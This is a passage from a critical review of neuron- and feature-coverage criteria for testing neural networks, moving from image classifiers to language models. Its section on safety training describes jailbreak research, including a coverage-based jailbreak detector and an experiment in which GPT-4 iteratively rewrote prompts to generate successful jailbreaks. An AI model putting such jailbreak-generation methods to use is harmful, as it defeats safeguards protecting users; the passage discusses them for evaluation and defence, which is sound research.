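If a neuron is active on 75 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct answers, its suspiciousness is 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. The most suspicious neurons in each layer form a pathway. Hashemifar and colleagues took images that the network had classified correctly, altered them to activate this pathway, and counted how many the network then misclassified.

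So the failing inputs did help to choose the pathways. That is legitimate for locating faults, but it builds in part of the correlation, because activating neurons that were selected for being active during failures will tend to produce failures. A tester could not infer anything from the result about coverage of pathways chosen without knowing the errors. Xie's paths do not have this problem, because they come from training images whether or not the network classified those images correctly.

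More seriously, Hashemifar and colleagues describe one of the two correlated quantities as the share of tests that failed, but it cannot be, because it is 100 percent for a CIFAR-10 network that classified 99.24 percent of the altered images correctly. The numbers instead fit the share of *failed* tests that activated the pathway. The other quantity is the share of *all* tests that activated it. If activating the pathway had no connection with failure, these two shares would be about equal in every setting, and their correlation would be close to 1.

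The paper also lists the network's accuracy on the altered images, which gives the actual failure rates. Each correlation below covers nine settings, which combine three networks with three pathway sizes. DeepFault is an earlier tool that looks for suspicious neurons without relevance propagation, and Ochiai is another formula for suspiciousness.

| Method | Images | Published correlation | Correlation with the actual failure rate |
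|---|---|---|---|
| New method, Tarantula | Digits | 1 | −0.06 |
| New method, Tarantula | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| DeepFault, Ochiai | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | −0.46 |

The recalculated values are only rough because there are so few settings, and they give no consistent sign that covering a suspicious pathway makes a test more likely to fail. For the new method on CIFAR-10, nearly all the tests activated the pathway, so coverage varied by less than one percentage point. The "fault detection rate" of 96.75 percent in the abstract is the average of the same misdescribed quantity, not the share of a network's faults that the method found.

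The networks classified only 15 to 52 percent of the new method's altered images correctly. However, the method changed the digit images about twice as much in total as DeepFault did, and larger changes usually cause more errors. To test whether activating the suspicious neurons caused the errors, researchers could activate an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, using image changes of the same size, and compare the failure rates.

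## 2024 to 2026: coverage criteria on language models

Nearly all the networks in the earlier experiments classify images or steer cars. Since 2024, researchers have also applied coverage criteria to language models. They first had to decide what counts as a neuron in these models and when to measure its output.

### Neurons in a transformer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, these lists pass through a series of blocks, each with two parts. The *attention* part updates each token's list using the lists of other tokens, so the model can treat "bank" differently next to "river". The *feed-forward* part then processes each list separately with ordinary layers of neurons.

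*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts outputs from both the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons. In the attention part, these are the joined outputs of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), before and after the layer that combines them. In the feed-forward part, they are the outputs of both layers. The definition excludes the queries, keys and values (intermediate numbers that determine how strongly tokens influence one another). By this definition, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights has about 745,000 neurons, not many more than the largest image network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested.

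But a transformer's neurons give a new output for every token, and researchers combine these outputs in different ways. Ren and colleagues average them over the input. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, mainly use the last token of the prompt, because in models that read from left to right only that token can draw on the whole prompt. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, look at every step *s* at which the model produces its answer:

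IHNC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*, *s*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T* and one step *s*}| / |*N*|

IHNC stands for instant hyperactive neuron coverage. A stricter version requires a neuron to exceed the threshold at more than *r* steps of the same answer.

Suppose a neuron's outputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on the three tokens of a prompt, and 0.1 and 0.8 on the two tokens of the answer. With *t* = 0.6, the definitions disagree:

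| Rule | Value compared with *t* | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.5 | no |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.4 | no |
| Any step of the answer | 0.8 | yes |
| More than one step of the answer | Only 0.8 is high enough | no |

Under the third rule, a longer answer gives each neuron more chances to count as covered, so a test suite's coverage can rise from answer length alone.

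### Which criteria are affordable

The main obstacle to using the older criteria on language models is the size of the training data. KMNC, NBC and SNAC, three of the DeepGauge criteria, need each neuron's range of outputs on that data. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal outputs for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002 percent of the training data. They therefore ruled out these three criteria, along with surprise coverage, path coverage and causality-aware coverage. That left neuron coverage, the two top-*k* criteria, TensorFuzz's distance measure and NLC.

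Ren and colleagues made almost the opposite choice, rejecting the top-*k* criteria as too resource-intensive but keeping the three that need activation ranges from the training data. They also kept causality-aware coverage but limited it to three layers.

The ranges reportedly came from the training set, but the results suggest a fairly small sample. SNAC was between 45 and 50 percent on 5,000 ordinary test texts. By the same rough calculation as for SNAC on the MNIST digits, this suggests that the ranges came from about five to six thousand texts, roughly as many as the test suite contained. An output beyond such a range is not very unusual for a model trained on billions of words.

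### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues list six models, from ALBERT with 12 million weights to LLaMA with 7 billion, and report detailed results mainly for BERT, T5 and LLaMA-2. They fine-tuned the models on four classification tasks: sorting news, judging the sentiment of reviews, recognising equivalent questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also used translation and summarisation. Their seven criteria were neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage, NLC and NLC+, a version of NLC that ignores tests that would lower its value.

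They first tested whether coverage responds to errors. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 versions that an attack program altered until the model misclassified them. Separately, they added 5,000 versions with similar alterations that left the model's answer unchanged. In their example, a model has to decide whether two questions are equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does.

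The harmless versions serve as a control, which the DeepGauge experiment lacked. Both additions are the same size and consist of altered copies of the original texts, so they differ mainly in whether the model fails on them.

The table gives the rise in coverage in percentage points, first with harmless noise and then with errors:

| Criterion | Decoder-only models (GPT-2, LLaMA) | Encoder-only models (BERT and relatives) | Encoder-decoder model (T5) |
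|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.75 | 1.9; 4.1 | 2.4; 2.6 | 2.8; 3.0 |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 3.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.9 | 4.2; 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6; 22.1 | 19.3; 19.8 | 20.8; 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8; 22.6 | 19.4; 20.1 | 20.6; 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1; 0.6 | 0.7; 1.0 | 0.5; 0.6 |

In the control, harmless typing mistakes raised SNAC by 21.8 points, so the 22.6-point rise is not strong evidence that the criterion detects errors.

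Ren and colleagues report an average advantage of errors over noise of 0.32 percent. Their results section also gives 0.28 percent, and averaging their published table gives about 0.23 percentage points. The difference is tiny by all three figures, but it is probably not pure chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons they tested. None of the tested comparisons for NLC or NLC+ was significant.

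The effect was larger than average in one case, the decoder-only models, where errors raised neuron coverage at *t* = 0.75 by more than twice as much as noise did. Even this may not be a response to failure. An attack program keeps altering a text until the model gets it wrong, so the erroneous texts may have had more alterations than the harmless ones, and the extra alterations alone could have raised coverage. Matching the two groups by number of alterations would settle this.

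### Variety and class balance

To test the second question, whether coverage reflects variety, Ren and colleagues adapted the experiment Yuan's team had used to test NLC on photographs. They compared three suites: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 near-copies made by slightly altering a small subset, and a larger number of such near-copies. A criterion passed if the different texts scored highest and the smaller suite of near-copies lowest.

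The criteria passed in 26 of 33 classification configurations (11 criteria and settings on three models) and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. One of the 26 passes is a mistake, because NLC+ on T5 was lower for the different texts (0.479) than for the larger suite of near-copies (0.481).

A pass also doesn't show how large the difference is. Neuron coverage at *t* = 0.5 passed on LLaMA-2 with 60.3, 58.8 and 58.6 percent, too close to be much use to a tester. NLC failed on the same model, scoring 0.180 for the different texts and 0.105 and 0.113 for the near-copies. It separated the different texts from the near-copies far more clearly than neuron coverage did, and failed only because it put the two suites of near-copies in the wrong order.

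In Yuan's experiment, the older criteria ranked noisy copies above real photographs, but here they usually ranked real texts first. This may be because noise can change every pixel of a photograph, while a typing mistake leaves most of a text unchanged.

The third question was about class balance. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On BERT, neuron coverage at *t* = 0.75 was 59, 67.5 and 83 percent. This agrees with the finding on images that neuron coverage rises with the number of classes.

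The test was probably easy. In 29 of the 33 configurations, the two-class suite has exactly the same published score as the variety experiment's original 5,000 texts, which were balanced across all the classes. That would make sense if these results come from the two datasets with only two classes, where both suites contain 2,500 texts from each class. The criteria would then have had to distinguish a suite with one class from a suite with both, which a tester could do by counting the model's answers.

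### Does guidance find more errors?

For the last question, Ren and colleagues altered 1,000 texts at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense, until they had 10,000 new ones. The guided searches kept altered texts that raised coverage and altered them further:

| Guidance | Texts out of 10,000 that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
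| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper gives the gain from guidance as 3.35 percent in its introduction and 4.56 percent in its abstract. The results support the abstract's figure: 20.45 percent with guidance and 15.89 percent without, a difference of 4.56 percentage points, or 29 percent more errors. The gain from neuron coverage alone was only 15 texts in 10,000, which could easily be due to chance.

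Accumulated changes could explain the larger gains. The unguided search seems to have altered only the original texts, whereas the guided searches could also alter texts they had already changed. The search with all three criteria kept a text if it raised coverage on any of them, so it probably accumulated the most changes. Neuron coverage has little room to rise, so a search guided by it would keep few texts, which fits its near-zero gain. An unguided search that kept the same number of texts at random would test this explanation.

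The comparison also gives each search the same number of texts but not the same amount of time. Using all three criteria took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. An unguided search could have used that time to try more texts.

Xie and colleagues compared a search guided by IHNC with one that kept texts at random. They tested LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models with questions and with text openings that a model might continue offensively, and counted false or toxic answers as defects. On one set of questions, LLaMA-2-7B failed 86 percent of the tests from the guided search and 60 percent of those from the random search. This is some of the best evidence that guidance helps in testing language models.

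It is still hard to know how many of the defects were real. The program deleted, inserted and swapped words at random, and other models judged the answers. A wrong answer to a garbled question may not be a fault, and a search for unusual activations might favour garbled questions. IHNC was above 90 percent in a separate experiment with 1,000 tests on the same model, so it is unclear how much it could guide a long search.

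*LeCov* contains eight other criteria. Four summarise the outputs of each attention head by their mean, variance or shape, and two cover ranges of the model's uncertainty. The best criterion for choosing which prompts to test first varied with the model and the dataset, so a tester would have to find out which one works before relying on it.

### Recognising attacks on a model's safety training

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a harmful answer anyway. In a study presented at ICSE in 2025, Zhou and colleagues examined whether jailbreaks activate different neurons than ordinary prompts do.

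They first grouped the internal outputs of Llama-2-7B-Chat for four kinds of prompt. By the last block, ordinary questions and their paraphrases formed one group, plainly harmful requests a second and jailbreaks a third. They then added 500 prompts of one kind at a time to 1,500 ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage by which neuron coverage of the attention outputs rose:

| Model | Threshold *t* | Paraphrases | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
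|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks instead of adding them, coverage still rose by 5 to 18 percent, so suite size does not explain the pattern. In the feed-forward layers, however, the same replacement changed coverage by only −1.9 to +1.1 percent. The four models also needed thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 50, so choosing *t* is no easier for language models than it was for image networks.

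The jailbreaks may have raised coverage because of how they are written. OPT and Pythia have no safety training to bypass, yet jailbreaks raised their coverage two to three times as much as plainly harmful requests did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates and instructions are one reason. Harmless requests in the same elaborate wording would have been the right control, much like the harmless typing mistakes in the later study.

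They also built a jailbreak detector that uses only the count of active attention neurons in each block, or 12 counts for OPT. Its accuracy averaged 93.6 percent across three models, including on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. But on Pythia it misclassified 18 percent of the ordinary questions in one dataset as attacks, which would be far too many for a public chatbot.

Success at detection is not evidence that a criterion measures test adequacy. The detector classifies one prompt at a time, whereas an adequacy criterion has to measure whether a whole suite leaves anything important untested. The detector might flag all of a thousand versions of one jailbreak, but a suite made up of them would test only one weakness. Activations can also differ when the model behaves well. Plainly harmful requests raised coverage more than paraphrases did on all four models, although a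 model that refuses such a request has passed the test.

A small experiment on generating jailbreaks comes closer to testing whether coverage is useful. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite prompts over five rounds, and chose which version to develop further either by its gain in coverage or at random. In the last round, the coverage-guided search succeeded 32 times and the random search 12 times. Both searches could build on earlier rewrites, so accumulated changes alone do not explain the gap. But the experiment used one model and five starting prompts, and choosing the longest or strangest rewrite might have worked just as well.

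### Learned features in place of neurons

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers now measure coverage of patterns across many neurons. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, do this for safety testing. They collect a layer's outputs for a small set of harmful prompts and use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which these outputs vary most. With *h*(*x*) for the layer's outputs on prompt *x*, μ<sub>0</sub> for their average over the harmful prompts and *v<sub>j</sub>* for the *j*-th direction, the prompt's score is

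*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = *v<sub>j</sub>*<sup>T</sup>(*h*(*x*) − μ<sub>0</sub>)

If a layer has two neurons whose outputs for a prompt differ from the average by 3 and 1, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the prompt's score is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.6. Six criteria measure how well a test suite covers these scores, separately or in combination.

Wei and colleagues want coverage to rise with effective jailbreaks but not with paraphrases or harmless prompts, and they report that their criteria meet this requirement better than neuron-based ones. They designed the criteria to meet it, which makes the result less surprising. The directions also come from existing harmful prompts, so a new kind of harm might vary along a direction that the analysis missed, and full coverage would not reveal the gap.

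A more general method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's outputs from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for concepts that benchmarks miss, using about 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. If a feature for medication doses stays inactive throughout a medical benchmark, a tester knows what kind of question to add, which testers can rarely learn from an inactive neuron.

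*Qwen-Scope* (2026) measures how quickly the number of active features levels off as questions are drawn from a benchmark. If the first 100 of 1,000 questions activate nearly all the features that the whole set does, the other 900 are largely repetitive. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy calculated from models' performance. That is good evidence that feature coverage describes a test set, but it does not show that a set that activates more features finds more faults. *Less is Enough* (2026) instead uses feature coverage to generate varied data.

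The list of features is uncertain. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore change a benchmark's coverage even if the benchmark and the language model stayed the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) states that an autoencoder cannot reliably recover a concept that is absent or very rare in its training data. Such a concept may have no feature, in which case coverage would not show whether the benchmark tests it.

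### Distance from current systems

The largest model in the three studies of neuron-based criteria has 27 billion weights, and several of the models date from 2018 or 2019. Ren and colleagues found similar results in models with 110 million to 7 billion weights, but this is weak evidence about frontier systems, which are much larger. Ren and colleagues also cut most texts to 128 tokens, while current systems may produce many thousands of tokens and use other software in a single task. Averaging a neuron's activation over so much text could hide a brief but important response, and counting a neuron as covered if it activates at any point could bring coverage close to 100 percent after a few tasks.

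All these criteria also require access to a model's activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online service normally return its text but not its activations. Outside testers can therefore measure coverage on models whose weights are public, but on most leading commercial systems they can do so only if the developer gives them access.
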